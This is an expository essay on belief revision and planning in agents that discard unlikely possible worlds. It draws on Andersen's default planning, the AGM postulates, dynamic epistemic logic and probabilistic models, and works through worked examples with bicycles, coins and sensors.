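# Belief revision in agents that discard unlikely possibilities

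## What does it mean to discard a possibility?

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, especially when the new information contradicts what it already believed. Formal theories usually assume that the agent has unlimited memory and keeps every possibility in its model, however unlikely, until evidence excludes it. A real agent may not have enough memory to do that. *Towards Theory-of-Mind agents using Automated Planning and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Andersen, 2015), a doctoral thesis on how artificial agents can make plans, gives the example of a bicycle owner who does not expect a theft. She leaves that possibility out of her model, even though she has no proof that the bicycle is still where she left it. If she returns and finds it gone, she must rebuild her model to account for its absence.

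Andersen takes this from everyday life and cites no psychology for it, and his conclusion is suitably modest. If people discard some possibilities without conclusive evidence against them, designers should at least consider letting artificial agents do the same. He calls this default planning. The agent keeps only the outcomes it believes in, while a more careful agent would keep every outcome it does not know to be impossible.

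### Worlds, plausibility, belief and knowledge

A possible world is one complete way things could be. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, defines it over a finite stock of basic facts: for each fact, a world contains either that fact or its negation, never both. Andersen leaves the bicycle example in words, but two basic facts are enough to model it, namely whether the bicycle is at the rack and whether a thief has taken it. That gives three worlds worth considering:

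- w₁: the bicycle is at the rack, and no thief has taken it.
- w₂: the bicycle is not at the rack, and no thief has taken it (the caretaker has moved it, say).
- w₃: the bicycle is not at the rack, because a thief has taken it.

The fourth combination, stolen and still at the rack, the owner can rule out from the start.

A plausibility order ranks the worlds from most to least expected, here w₁, then w₂, then w₃. It is a relation ≤, where w ≤ v means that w is at least as plausible as v. The relation must be transitive and must compare every pair of worlds, though ties are allowed. Andersen's single-agent models also require every non-empty set of worlds to have a most plausible member, so that the agent always has something to believe. The ranking means that the agent is sure that the actual world is among the most plausible ones until there is evidence against them. It is not based on probabilities,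 and Andersen explicitly rejects reading it as one world being fourteen times as likely as another.

An agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds, and knows whatever is true in every world it has not ruled out. So the owner believes that her bicycle is at the rack but does not know it, since she has not ruled out w₂ and w₃. She knows only much weaker claims, such as that if the bicycle is at the rack, then no thief has taken it.

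An agent can believe something for a long time without knowing it. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern describe an engineer who tests a circuit by setting its inputs and reading its outputs. They rank worlds with fewer faulty components as more plausible. If every output so far is correct, the engineer believes that no component is faulty, but she does not know it, because a fault might show up only with inputs she hasn't tested.

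### The AGM postulates and the order behind them

The dominant account of rational revision is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The field around it grew partly out of programmers' methods for updating databases and partly out of philosophical work on how scientific theories and probability assignments should change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). In the AGM model, an agent's beliefs form a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. No real agent can draw all these conclusions, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading K as what the agent is committed to believing, which may be more than it actually believes.

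Write K * φ for the result of revising K by a new sentence φ. There are eight postulates:

1. Closure: K * φ is again a belief set.
2. Success: K * φ contains φ.
3. Inclusion: K * φ contains nothing beyond what follows from K and φ together.
4. Vacuity: if K does not contradict φ, then K * φ contains everything that follows from K and φ together.
5. Consistency: if φ is not itself a contradiction, K * φ is consistent.
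6. Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences produce the same revision.
7. Superexpansion: revising by "φ and ψ" gives nothing beyond what follows from K * φ and ψ together.
8. Subexpansion: if K * φ does not contradict ψ, then revising by "φ and ψ" gives everything that follows from K * φ and ψ together.

Under Inclusion and Vacuity, an agent that receives news compatible with its old beliefs adds it, draws the consequences and gives nothing up. Success is the most controversial of the eight postulates, since an agent might reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept from anyone. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter 2014) describes a patient who believes her doctor about a throat infection but ignores the doctor's opinion that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. Success is a fair idealisation when the agent sees something for itself, such as an empty rack.

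The hard case is news that contradicts K. Here the postulates fix a range of acceptable revisions without picking one, and something further has to do the picking. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that a plausibility order can always play this part. An operator satisfies all eight postulates exactly when each belief set K has an order ≤K over the possible worlds such that

Mods(K * φ) = min(Mods(φ), ≤K)

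where Mods(φ) is the set of worlds in which φ is true. After learning φ, the agent believes whatever holds in the most plausible φ-worlds. The order must be "faithful" to K, which means that when K is consistent, the worlds in which all of K is true are exactly the most plausible ones. The correspondence also runs the other way: *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) states, for propositional logic and with the postulates condensed to six, that every assignment of faithful orders yields a revision operator that satisfies them.

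When the bicycle's owner sees an empty rack, only w₂ and w₃ fit what she sees. Since w₂ is the more plausible, the rule has her believe that someone has moved the bicycle and that no thief was involved. If the caretaker then tells her he watched a man cut the lock, only w₃ fits, and she believes the bicycle was stolen.

Neither w₂ nor w₃ was among the worlds she believed in at the start. This happens whenever φ contradicts K, because the minimum is taken from Mods(φ), and the agent believed in none of those worlds. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* illustrates this with a picture due to Adam Grove. The believed worlds form a disc, surrounded by wider and wider spheres of less plausible worlds, and the revised beliefs lie where φ meets the narrowest sphere it touches. The formula therefore presupposes an order over all the worlds, including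 disbelieved ones. An agent that has kept only the central disc can still revise correctly by a sentence compatible with its beliefs, because Inclusion and Vacuity then require only the part of the disc where φ holds. But if φ holds only outside the disc, the agent has no worlds from which to take the minimum.

An agent that stores only its most plausible world cannot work out from its beliefs how to rank the other worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob holds the first, together with the belief that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. Their belief sets are identical. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still believes that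 Ms. Smith will vote for it, while Bob concludes that she won't. They agreed on the most plausible world but disagreed about which came next. Storing only the most plausible world therefore doesn't determine whether an agent should revise its beliefs as Abe does or as Bob does.

An agent that has lost its order can treat all the disbelieved worlds as equally implausible, which logicians call full-meet revision. This satisfies the AGM postulates, as Aravanis notes, though critics have objected to its implausible outcomes. For example, on seeing the empty rack, the bicycle owner would believe that the rack is empty but have no view on whether a thief or the caretaker was responsible. She would also lose any other beliefs in the old K, such as those about her keys or her job, unless they followed from the empty rack. Satisfying the postulates is therefore not enough, because the agent also needs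 to recover a good explanation of what it has seen, and consistency doesn't guarantee one.

### Events and the product update

AGM revision also assumes that the facts don't change while the agent learns about them, but a theft changes them. Friedman and Halpern give the example of a database that places Table 7 in Office 1 and then receives an entry placing it in Office 2. The old entry may have been wrong, or someone may have moved the table. Friedman and Halpern argue that the assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because it only requires that the truth of each sentence stay fixed. A sentence about a specific time, such as "the bicycle was at the rack at noon", stays true whatever happens at one o'clock. Andersen instead models the change itself.

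He works in dynamic epistemic logic, the logic of how knowledge and belief change when things happen. It represents an action as an "event model", a set of events ranked by plausibility. Each event has a precondition (what must be true for it to occur) and a postcondition (which facts it changes). The "product update" applies an action to a set of worlds by pairing each world with each event whose precondition it meets. Every pair (w, e) is a new world, with the facts of w altered as e prescribes, so m worlds and k events can produce up to m × k new worlds. The update ranks the pairs by their events first, so (w, e) is more plausible than (v, f) if e is more plausible than f. If the events tie, the earlier ranking of w and v decides. In Andersen's example, a coin biased towards heads starts heads up in plain view, and an agent shuffles it under a dice cup. Shuffling consists of two events,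 landing heads and landing tails, with heads the more plausible, so one world becomes two. The agent now believes, but does not know, that the coin shows heads. Lifting the cup also consists of two events, one that can occur only if the coin shows heads and one that can occur only if it shows tails. These two events tie, so the heads world remains more plausible and she expects to see heads. The percept, which is what she observes immediately after the action, then removes whichever world does not fit it.

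### Discarding, and three things that resemble it

An agent can rank a world low and still keep it. An owner who ranks w₃ last has to store it, but she can still consider it when the caretaker mentions the man with the bolt cutters. Friedman and Halpern's engineer also keeps her unlikely possibilities. When an output contradicts all her favoured explanations, she abandons them all and adopts the smallest sets of faults that fit everything she has observed. These new explanations are more complicated than the old ones, but they were in her model from the first test.

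An agent needs evidence to rule out a world. If the owner looks out of the window and sees her bicycle at the rack, w₂ and w₃ contradict what she has seen, and she will never need to restore them as long as she saw correctly. Friedman and Halpern use the word "discarded" for this step as well. Andersen calls it "epistemically safe" because an agent that removes only worlds it knows to be false always keeps the actual world.

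An agent may also never have conceived of a world. Andersen gives an example close to this, in which a shopper at a records fair withdraws cash from a machine and loses it to a pickpocket on the way back. His model of the withdrawal includes the theft as an unlikely event that the shopper would not notice. In his first version, however, paying in cash has only one event, whose precondition is that she has cash. When the payment fails, no world, however implausible, can be paired with an event that fits, so she has nothing to revise to. Andersen fixes this by adding to every action a failure event that occurs when no other event's precondition holds, and he notes that a program could do this automatically. The fix works in this case because the description of the withdrawal already included the theft. If the designer had not thought of pickpockets, the observation that the account held money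 would have left only worlds in which she still had the cash, and the failed payment would have remained inexplicable.

Discarding a world means removing it because it seems unlikely, without having evidence against it. The owner discards w₂ and w₃ if she deletes them without anyone looking out of a window. The worlds she still represents are her kept set. In default planning, the designer can choose how much to keep. A restriction of degree 0 keeps only the most plausible worlds, degree 1 adds the next level of the order, and so on. At degree 0, the owner keeps only w₁. Everything true in w₁ is then true in every world she represents, so if she tests for knowledge by checking her kept set, her mere belief that the bicycle is at the rack will pass as knowledge. Andersen says that a planning agent ordinarily knows that the actual world is among those it is considering, but in default planning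 it only believes this.

If that belief is false, the next percept may contradict everything in the kept set. The owner is still better off than someone who had never heard of bicycle thieves, because she can derive w₃ again from her starting model and her descriptions of what can happen. Andersen's agent stores both, along with a record of its actions and percepts, and uses them when a percept contradicts its whole kept set.

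## Why would an agent discard what it has not ruled out?

An agent that discards a possible world may have to work it out again later. Andersen accepts this risk because he thinks there are too many worlds for an agent with limited resources to track. He does not measure the resources that tracking requires, and says only that it is easy to imagine them becoming too great in larger domains. How strong his reason is depends on how quickly worlds multiply and whether an agent has to list them to remember them.

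### How quickly worlds multiply

With n independent basic facts, there are 2ⁿ possible worlds. Ten facts allow 1,024 worlds, twenty allow about a million and forty allow about 1.1 trillion. An agent that stored one byte per world would need about a terabyte for forty facts. Three hundred facts allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds, which no computer could list. Connections between facts lower the count (a stolen bicycle cannot also be at the rack), but each additional unrelated fact doubles it.

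An agent can start with one possible world and produce the rest by acting. Suppose it has three of Andersen's coins, each biased towards heads and lying heads up beside its own dice cup. The agent shuffles the coins under their cups one at a time, in order, and never looks. The table ranks the resulting worlds from most to least plausible, with THH meaning that only the first coin shows tails. A full-tracking agent keeps every world it has not ruled out, while a discarding agent cuts its model back to degree 0 or degree 1 after each shuffle.

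| After | Full-tracking agent | Degree 1 | Degree 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle | HHH, THH | HHH, THH | HHH |
| Second shuffle | HHH, THH, HTH, TTH | HHH, THH | HHH |
| Third shuffle | HHH, THH, HTH, TTH, HHT, THT, HTT, TTT | HHH, THH | HHH |

With twenty coins, the full-tracking agent forms 2,097,150 world-event pairs and ends up with 1,048,576 worlds. The agent at degree 0 forms two pairs at each shuffle and drops one, so it forms forty in all and never holds more than two worlds at once.

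In the degree 1 column, the agent remembers that the first coin may show tails but has forgotten that the other two may, although all three coins have the same bias. This happens because the product update compares worlds by their latest event first, so it ranks TTH above HHT even though TTH requires two unlikely events and HHT only one. An agent that keeps a fixed number of levels may therefore keep a strange selection of possibilities.

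An agent can avoid some of the growth without discarding anything. If it shuffles one coin twenty times, over a million sequences of events are possible, but the coin can end up in only two positions. Andersen, Bolander and Jensen (2013), in *Don't Plan for the Unexpected*, prove that when only one agent's beliefs are involved, that agent can merge worlds in which the same basic facts hold. The merged world takes the higher of the two rankings, and the agent's beliefs and knowledge stay the same. After merging, a model over n facts never has more than 2ⁿ worlds, however long the agent acts. A full-tracking agent can therefore handle a long history involving few facts, but it still has trouble when there are many.

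Discarding also saves nothing when the agent has no expectations. If the coins are fair, heads and tails are equally likely at every shuffle, so all eight worlds are equally plausible and an agent at degree 0 keeps them all.

### What the complexity results imply

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve the hardest cases grows with the length of the problem's description. Andersen collects the main results for planning. If an agent knows the current state and the exact effect of each action, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The agent can solve such a problem with modest (polynomial) memory but may need exponential time. If actions can turn out in several ways and the agent always sees which outcome occurred, the problem is EXP-complete, and the time for the hardest cases grows exponentially. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings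 and can let later actions depend on what it observes, the problem is 2EXP-complete, and the time can grow as the exponential of an exponential.

Uncertainty makes planning harder because the agent has to reason about sets of worlds. Five facts allow 32 worlds, but 2³², or more than four billion, sets of worlds that the agent might be unable to tell apart. An agent at degree 0 with one most plausible world, and one most plausible outcome for each action, plans almost as if it knew the state, so its task is close to the first and easiest of these problems. Because it is solving an easier problem rather than solving the hard one faster, its plan can fail in circumstances that a solution to the hard problem would have covered.

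These results also concern worst cases. Andersen points out that planning programs generate only a fraction of the possible states, using a short description of what each action does, as people play chess by knowing the rules rather than memorising positions. An agent may therefore never have to list all 2ⁿ worlds.

Revising beliefs is computationally hard even for an agent that stores sentences instead of listing worlds. *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob, 1992) examines the problem of deciding whether a given sentence follows from a revised set of beliefs. For most of the revision methods it considers, this problem is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe, but have not proved, to be harder than NP. The hard part is finding the closest worlds that fit the new information. An agent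 that discards unlikely worlds avoids that search until an observation contradicts every world it has kept, so discarding is worthwhile only if such observations are rare.

### Storing the order

A full-tracking agent must store the plausibility order as well as the worlds. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2023) compares four ways to do this. The most direct is to list every pair of worlds in which the first is at least as plausible as the second. For twenty facts, the list has more than half a trillion pairs. A second way is to write one sentence for each level of the order. This can be far shorter, because a short sentence may describe thousands of worlds, but an order with a million levels still needs about a million sentences.

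The other two methods store the revisions that produced the order and calculate the order from them when the agent needs it. One uses natural revision, which moves the most plausible worlds where the new sentence is true to the top and leaves the rest as they were. The other uses lexicographic revision, which places every world where the new sentence is true above every world where it is false and otherwise keeps the old order. Liberatore proves that a history of natural revisions takes about as much space as storing one sentence per level. A history of lexicographic revisions never takes much more space than the other methods, and it can be exponentially shorter.

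The coins are an example of the exponential gap. If all eight worlds start tied, revising lexicographically by "the first coin shows heads", "the second coin shows heads" and "the third coin shows heads" produces exactly the eight-level order in the last row of the table. Twenty such sentences produce an order with 1,048,576 levels. Liberatore uses orders of this form to prove that writing out the levels can take exponentially more space.

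So a full-tracking agent does not always need an exponential amount of memory. This weakens the usual argument for discarding but doesn't remove it, because some orders have no short description. There are (2ⁿ)! ways of ranking 2ⁿ worlds without ties, too many for any notation to describe them all briefly. The sequel *Can we forget how we learned?* (2024) notes that some histories of lexicographic revisions are very long, which makes it important to cut redundant revisions. Cutting them leaves the order unchanged, so the agent loses no information. If the history is still too long, the agent has to give up some information, and Liberatore leaves open how to shrink an order below a given size while losing as little as possible. Keeping only the top levels is one simple answer, though the degree 1 agent's treatment of the coins suggests that it isn't always a good one.

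### From planning for the expected to forgetting the rest

Default planning grew out of a less drastic method, in which the agent plans only for what it expects but still remembers the alternatives. Andersen and colleagues explain it with a woman at the top of an unlit stairwell who wants to reach her basement unharmed. If she goes down in the dark, she will probably trip. If the light is on, she is certain to get down safely. There is a switch beside her, and she believes, but does not know, that the bulb works. They distinguish four kinds of plan:

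- A strong plan achieves the goal in every outcome the agent has not ruled out.
- A strong plausibility plan achieves it in all the most plausible outcomes.
- A weak plausibility plan achieves it in at least one of the most plausible outcomes. It differs from the previous kind only when several outcomes tie.
- A weak plan achieves it in at least one possible outcome, however unlikely.

Each kind of plan also meets the conditions for every kind listed below it. Walking straight down in the dark is only a weak plan, because she needs luck not to trip. She has no strong plan, because the bulb may be broken and she cannot replace it. Flicking the switch and then going down is a strong plausibility plan, and it is clearly what she should do. The traditional categories don't identify it, because no plan is strong and weak planning gives her no reason to prefer the switch to the dark.

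If she has a spare bulb, a strong plan exists. She flicks the switch, and if the stairwell stays dark, she turns the switch off, replaces the bulb, turns the switch back on and goes down. To find this plan, she must consider that the bulb might be broken before she touches the switch, even though she doesn't expect it to be. If the spare might be broken too, she again has no strong plan.

The search for a plan forms a tree that alternates between the agent's choice of action and the outcomes it will be able to tell apart afterwards. A strong plan needs a solution beneath every outcome, while a strong plausibility plan needs one only beneath the most plausible outcomes. Andersen and colleagues conclude that if both searches explore the tree in the same order, the search for a strong plausibility plan never expands more of it than the search for a strong plan. They report no running times,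 and their result allows both searches to expand the same amount. The difference could still be very large. If each of ten actions has one expected and one unexpected outcome, a strong plan may have to cover 1,024 sequences of outcomes, while a strong plausibility plan may have to cover just one.

The woman who follows a strong plausibility plan still remembers that the bulb may be broken. Her planning tree includes both the lit stairwell and the dark one, but she has planned no actions for the dark one. If the light fails to come on, she can start planning again from there. Andersen thinks that remembering every such alternative is still a lot to expect of an agent.

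Default planning leaves the dark stairwell out of the tree. At degree 0, the woman would start with only the world in which the bulb works, and flicking the switch would lead only to a lit stairwell. If the stairwell stayed dark, no world she had kept would fit what she saw, a state called the empty model. But default planning saves memory, because it stores neither the unlikely outcomes nor the worlds that later actions would have produced from them.

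Planning only for expected outcomes already saves much of the effort of deliberation, so the success of plausibility planning doesn't show that an agent should also discard unlikely possibilities. The case for discarding them depends on how much effort it takes to store them and update them after every action. Andersen also recommends plausibility planning only when the agent can recover from surprises, and discarding possibilities makes recovery harder.

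### Belief as a way of simplifying

Gilbert Harman defended simplification on more general grounds in *Change in View* (1986). Under his principle of clutter avoidance, people should not fill their limited minds with trivial beliefs. He was mainly concerned with the endless logical consequences of existing beliefs. Someone who believes that it is Tuesday has no reason to store the belief that it is either Tuesday or raining. Unlikely possibilities can be clutter too, but discarding them differs from discarding trivial consequences, which a person can derive again from the beliefs she has kept. The bicycle owner cannot derive the possibility of a theft from her belief that the bicycle is at the rack.

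Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder argue in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2014) that believing a claim involves being disposed to treat it as true by default when reasoning. This default is useful because people don't have time to weigh every uncertainty whenever they decide something. The owner plans to cycle home without considering how likely a theft is. But she might well override the default and think about theft if she needed the bicycle to reach a hospital in time. She couldn't do this if she had deleted the possibility, so the account supports ignoring it for now better than it supports deleting it.

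Julia Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019), considers people who ignore small chances of error in one context and need to consider them in the next. If they had to recalculate all their probabilities each time they changed contexts, the calculation would be so complicated that having beliefs would no longer simplify their reasoning. She argues that they must use simpler methods, which can leave their beliefs and degrees of confidence incoherent. Similarly, an agent that discards unlikely possibilities gains little from a small model if it often needs a lot of computation to recover what it discarded.

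These arguments treat outright belief as something an agent has alongside its degrees of confidence. Delgrande's *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* makes this idea precise. He observes that people who have driven to work will generally say that their car is where they parked it, not that it is very probably there. If pressed, they will admit that someone may have stolen or towed it. In his model, the agent assigns a probability to every possible world. It then takes the smallest set of most probable worlds whose total probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and believes outright whatever is true in all of them.

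Suppose that each of the three coins lands heads with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that the threshold is also 0.9. The world HHH has probability 0.729, which is below the threshold. Each world with exactly one tail has probability 0.081, and the agent must include all three such worlds to pass the threshold, for a total of 0.972. It therefore believes that at most one coin shows tails, but does not believe that all three show heads. Andersen's agent does believe that all three show heads, because HHH alone is most plausible.

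The difference grows with the number of coins. With twenty, the world in which they all show heads is still more probable than any other single world, but its probability is only about 0.12. An agent at degree 0 discards all the other worlds, which together have a probability of 0.88, so the set it keeps is probably wrong, even though each shuffle gave it good reason to expect heads. Andersen's order contains no probabilities, so the agent cannot tell this from the order.

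### Ignoring a possibility without forgetting it

Delgrande's picture suggests that an agent need not discard worlds. It could keep its degrees of confidence and ignore the unlikely worlds only while deciding what to do. It would then have simple beliefs to plan with, and later evidence could still restore a world it had been ignoring.

Delgrande's *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Noisy Sensors* shows how evidence of this kind accumulates. A sensor reports whether a light is on and is right 80% of the time. An agent with no prior opinion gives a probability of 0.5 to the light being on. After one report that it is on, Bayes' rule raises this to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8, and a second such report raises it to about 0.94.

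Now suppose the agent starts out fairly sure that the light is off, and gives "on" a probability of only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.9, it believes outright that the light is off. Four successive reports of "on" raise the probability to about 0.17, 0.46, 0.77 and 0.93. The agent gives up its old belief after the first report and believes that the light is on after the fourth. Its outright beliefs violate the AGM postulate of Success, since it doesn't accept "on" after the first report. Delgrande proves that his agent will accept such a claim after enough repetitions.

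An agent that had discarded the possibility that the light is on would have no probability left to raise. Because the sensor is sometimes wrong, no report would contradict the possibilities the agent kept, so it could receive a hundred reports that the light is on and still believe that it is off. Keeping small probabilities therefore has an advantage over discarding them when the evidence is unreliable.

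Ignoring unlikely possibilities while deciding reduces deliberation, but in its simplest form it doesn't reduce memory use or updating. With twenty coins and a threshold of 0.9, an agent that treats equally probable worlds alike could plan using only the 6,196 worlds, out of 1,048,576, in which at most four coins show tails. However, it would still have to store a probability for every world and revise them all whenever it received relevant evidence.

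In a better form of the reply, the agent stores its confidence compactly. Because the coins are independent, it needs only twenty probabilities, one for each coin, and can find the probability of any world by multiplying. A discarding agent at degree 0 has to store twenty facts, one for each coin, to describe its single remaining world. It has discarded every alternative and saved hardly any memory, so saving memory is not a good reason to discard anything in this case.

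The memory argument is stronger when facts depend on one another. Suppose a reliable witness looks under all the cups and says that at least three coins show tails. The coins are then no longer independent, so twenty separate probabilities cannot represent what the agent has learned. The agent can store the statement alongside the original probabilities, but it must then take the statement into account whenever it asks how a particular coin is lying. This is easy with one statement. With many statements that connect the coins in different ways, the calculation can become intractable, even though storing them takes little memory. An agent at degree 0 avoids this calculation because it has only one world to check. But in that world fewer than three coins show tails, so the witness's statement leaves the agent with the empty model.

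## How can an agent tell that it has discarded the truth?

When the witness counts at least three tails, the degree 0 agent knows that something has gone wrong, because the report contradicts every world it kept. Evidence is often less decisive. It can count heavily against every kept world without contradicting any of them, and an agent that waits for a contradiction will then keep trusting worlds it has good reason to abandon.

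### The empty model

Andersen uses the shopper at the records fair to illustrate outright contradiction. Before she goes to the cash machine, she tries to pay by debit card. She believes that her account has money and that the seller's card reader works, and at degree 0 she keeps only the world in which both are true. The payment fails. It would have gone through in the world she kept, so the percept removes that world and leaves her with none. At degree 1 she would also have kept a world in which the reader is broken, and the failed payment would have left her with that one.

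An agent with no worlds believes every sentence, because it has no world in which the sentence is false. The shopper therefore believes both that she has paid and that she hasn't. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, describe the same outcome for ordinary revision. When no world fits the new sentence, the agent ends up with the inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence.

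Planning fails in the same way when no worlds remain. Andersen's agent may perform an action if every world it considers possible meets the precondition of at least one of the action's events. With no worlds, every action meets this test and every goal counts as true. A program that checked only whether its goal was true would stop and report that it had bought the records. An agent that uses probabilities gets no answer, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the evidence, which is zero here.

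The agent can avoid these absurdities by checking whether it has any worlds left, which takes almost no computation. Andersen's agent checks after every action, and it goes back to its history and rebuilds the model only if the updated one is empty.

If the percepts are accurate and the agent's descriptions of its actions are complete, an empty model proves that the agent has discarded the truth. But an agent can also discard the truth and still have worlds left in its model. For example, the shopper who loses her cash to the pickpocket has a consistent but false model until she tries to pay.

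Andersen also describes an error that later percepts may never expose. An agent tosses a biased coin out of sight and keeps only the world where it lands heads. It then receives a soft update, such as a hint from a bystander, which makes tails more plausible without ruling out heads. A full-tracking agent now ranks the tails world as most plausible and believes that the coin shows tails. The discarding agent has no tails world to rank, so it still believes that the coin shows heads, and it never starts to revise because its model isn't empty.

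Andersen considers trimming actions as well as worlds. At degree 0, the agent would then keep only the hint's most plausible event, which can occur only if the coin shows tails. The heads world could not be paired with that event, so the model would become empty and the agent would revise. Andersen gives two versions of this remedy but likes neither, because one requires an awkward double trimming and the other can leave the agent with more levels than its designer asked for.

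### The silent error

Probabilities make it possible to say how bad the evidence must be before an agent should doubt its kept set. Suppose that, before discarding anything, the agent gives a total probability of ε to the worlds it is about to discard and 1 − ε to those it will keep. It then receives some evidence. Let L_D be the probability of that evidence if the truth is in the discarded set, and L_K its probability if the truth is in the kept set. (Where a set contains several worlds, these are averages, weighted by how probable each world was.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that the truth is in the discarded set is now

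εL_D / (εL_D + (1 − ε)L_K)

Suppose the bicycle's owner thinks there is a 1% chance that her bicycle has gone, and discards that possibility. A friend then phones to say he walked past the rack and her bicycle isn't there. If it has gone, the chance of such a call is 0.9. If it is still there, he must have overlooked it, and the chance of that is only 0.005. By the formula, the chance that it has gone is now 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.00495), or about 0.65. She should now think her bicycle has probably gone, but she makes the silent error of still believing it is there, because friends do sometimes overlook bicycles and so the call contradicts nothing in her kept set.

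Dividing the probability of the discarded set by that of the kept set gives (ε / (1 − ε)) × (L_D / L_K). The discarded set is therefore the likelier of the two as soon as

L_K / L_D < ε / (1 − ε)

With ε at 0.01, the right-hand side is 1/99. The friend's call has a ratio of 0.005 to 0.9, or 1/180, which is well below it. If the friend instead had a 2% chance of overlooking the bicycle, the ratio would be 1/45, and the probability that the bicycle had gone would be only about 0.31.

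The evidence can arrive gradually. Suppose an agent has discarded a 1% chance that the light is on, and it uses the sensor that is right 80% of the time. Each report of "on" is four times as probable if the light is on as if it is off. After one, two, three and four such reports, the probability that the light is on should be about 0.04, 0.14, 0.39 and 0.72. The silent error begins with the fourth report, when the light is more likely to be on than off. An agent that checks each observation separately for signs of trouble would miss the error, because the sensor reports "on" a fifth of the time even when the light is off, so no single report is remarkable.

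The agent also cannot find the error by looking at its updated probabilities. The owner's kept set contains one world, to which she gives probability 1. Bayes' rule multiplies this by 0.005 and then divides by the total, which is also 0.005, so she is as certain as before. The same problem arises with a larger kept set, because its probabilities always add up to 1 after the division. Only the divisor, L_K, shows the poor fit, so an agent that wants an early warning has to check L_K before discarding it.

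An agent can also make a silent error before it receives any evidence. The agent that shuffled twenty biased coins and kept only the world of twenty heads discarded worlds with a total probability of 0.88. The world it kept would become more likely than the rest combined only if the agent received evidence more than seven times as probable in that world as in the discarded ones taken together.

### Reconsidering after improbable news

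Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes that an agent treat improbable news as a sign that it may have chosen the wrong model of the world. The agent has several models, each of which assigns probabilities to events, and it gives each model a probability of being the right one. It acts as if the most probable model were true rather than averaging the models. When news arrives, the agent checks the probability that the chosen model assigned to it. If that probability is above a fixed threshold, the agent updates the model by Bayes' rule. If it is at or below the threshold, the agent returns to its full list of models, updates their probabilities in light of the news, and picks whichever is now most probable.

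Ortoleva's working paper of the same title (2010) illustrates this with an investor who relies on an economic model until a financial crisis to which the model gave a very low probability. To show how the two steps work together with invented numbers, suppose she gives 0.9 to a calm model, in which a crisis has probability 0.01, and 0.1 to a turbulent model, in which it has probability 0.2. The crisis falls below her threshold of 0.05, so she compares 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 with 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and switches to the turbulent model. If the turbulent model had given a crisis a probability of only 0.05, she would have compared 0.009 with 0.005 and kept the calm model, so an event below the threshold makes her reconsider her model but not necessarily change it.

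With a threshold of zero, she reconsiders only after an event that had probability zero in her model. Such an event is the probabilistic counterpart of Andersen's empty model. She therefore updates as an ordinary Bayesian whenever Bayes' rule applies, and reconsiders when it doesn't.

Ortoleva derives the rule from conditions on an agent's choices. Economists usually require Dynamic Consistency, meaning that news that an event has occurred should not change how the agent ranks two options that differ only if that event occurs. He replaces this with Dynamic Coherence, a condition on circular reactions to news. Suppose an agent would be sure that the match is off if told of rain, sure that the pub is full if told that the match is off, and sure of rain if told that the pub is full. Dynamic Coherence requires the agent to make the same choices after hearing of rain as after hearing that the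 pub is full. He proves that an agent satisfies this condition, along with standard assumptions about expected utility, exactly when some version of his rule describes its behaviour. The threshold can be zero exactly when the agent also satisfies Dynamic Consistency.

This theorem describes a pattern of behaviour without showing that it is wise. Ortoleva aims partly to account for evidence that people overreact to unexpected news. He also gives reasons why someone might use one model at a time, including the effort of estimating several, and these resemble Andersen's reason for discarding worlds. But the investor keeps the unused turbulent model on her list, so she can calculate how well it would have predicted the crisis. An agent that has discarded its alternatives knows L_K but has no L_D to compare it with.

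### Missed errors and false alarms

Such an agent can get some protection by storing ε, the probability that it discarded. L_D is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the discarded set can be likelier than the kept set only if L_K is below ε / (1 − ε). If the agent discarded 1%, the kept set therefore remains likelier whenever it gives the evidence a total probability of more than about 0.0101.

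A threshold below this limit can miss errors. The investor who gives 0.1 to the turbulent model would need a threshold of at least 1/9 to be safe. With a threshold of 0.05, she would not react to news that has a probability of 0.06 in the calm model and 0.9 in the turbulent one. Multiplying these by her prior probabilities for the models gives 0.054 for calm and 0.09 for turbulent, which favours switching.

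Setting the threshold at the limit catches every silent error but also causes false alarms, because evidence can be improbable without counting against the agent's beliefs. If an agent that believes the light is off receives 21 reports in a row that it is off, its kept set gives this run a probability of 0.8²¹, or about 0.009. This is below the limit, so the alarm would sound even though every report agreed with the agent's belief. Describing evidence in more detail also lowers its probability. An investor may not be surprised to learn that the market fell, but hardly any model gives a high probability to a fall of exactly 3.217%.

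If the agent could calculate both likelihoods, false alarms would be rare. When its probabilities are right and the truth is in the kept set, Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, implies that the ratio L_K / L_D has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever falling to 1/99, however many observations the agent makes. The 21 reports of "off" would cause no alarm, because they were far more probable with the light off than with it on. An agent that deletes its alternatives loses this test because it can no longer calculate L_D.

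Ortoleva (2014) extends his rule to a cautious agent that uses a set of priors. This agent reconsiders unless every prior gives the news a probability above the threshold. The analogous rule for a discarding agent would make it reconsider whenever a single kept world fitted the evidence badly, even if another fitted it perfectly. The average over the kept set, L_K, is a better guide to whether the set as a whole fits the evidence badly.

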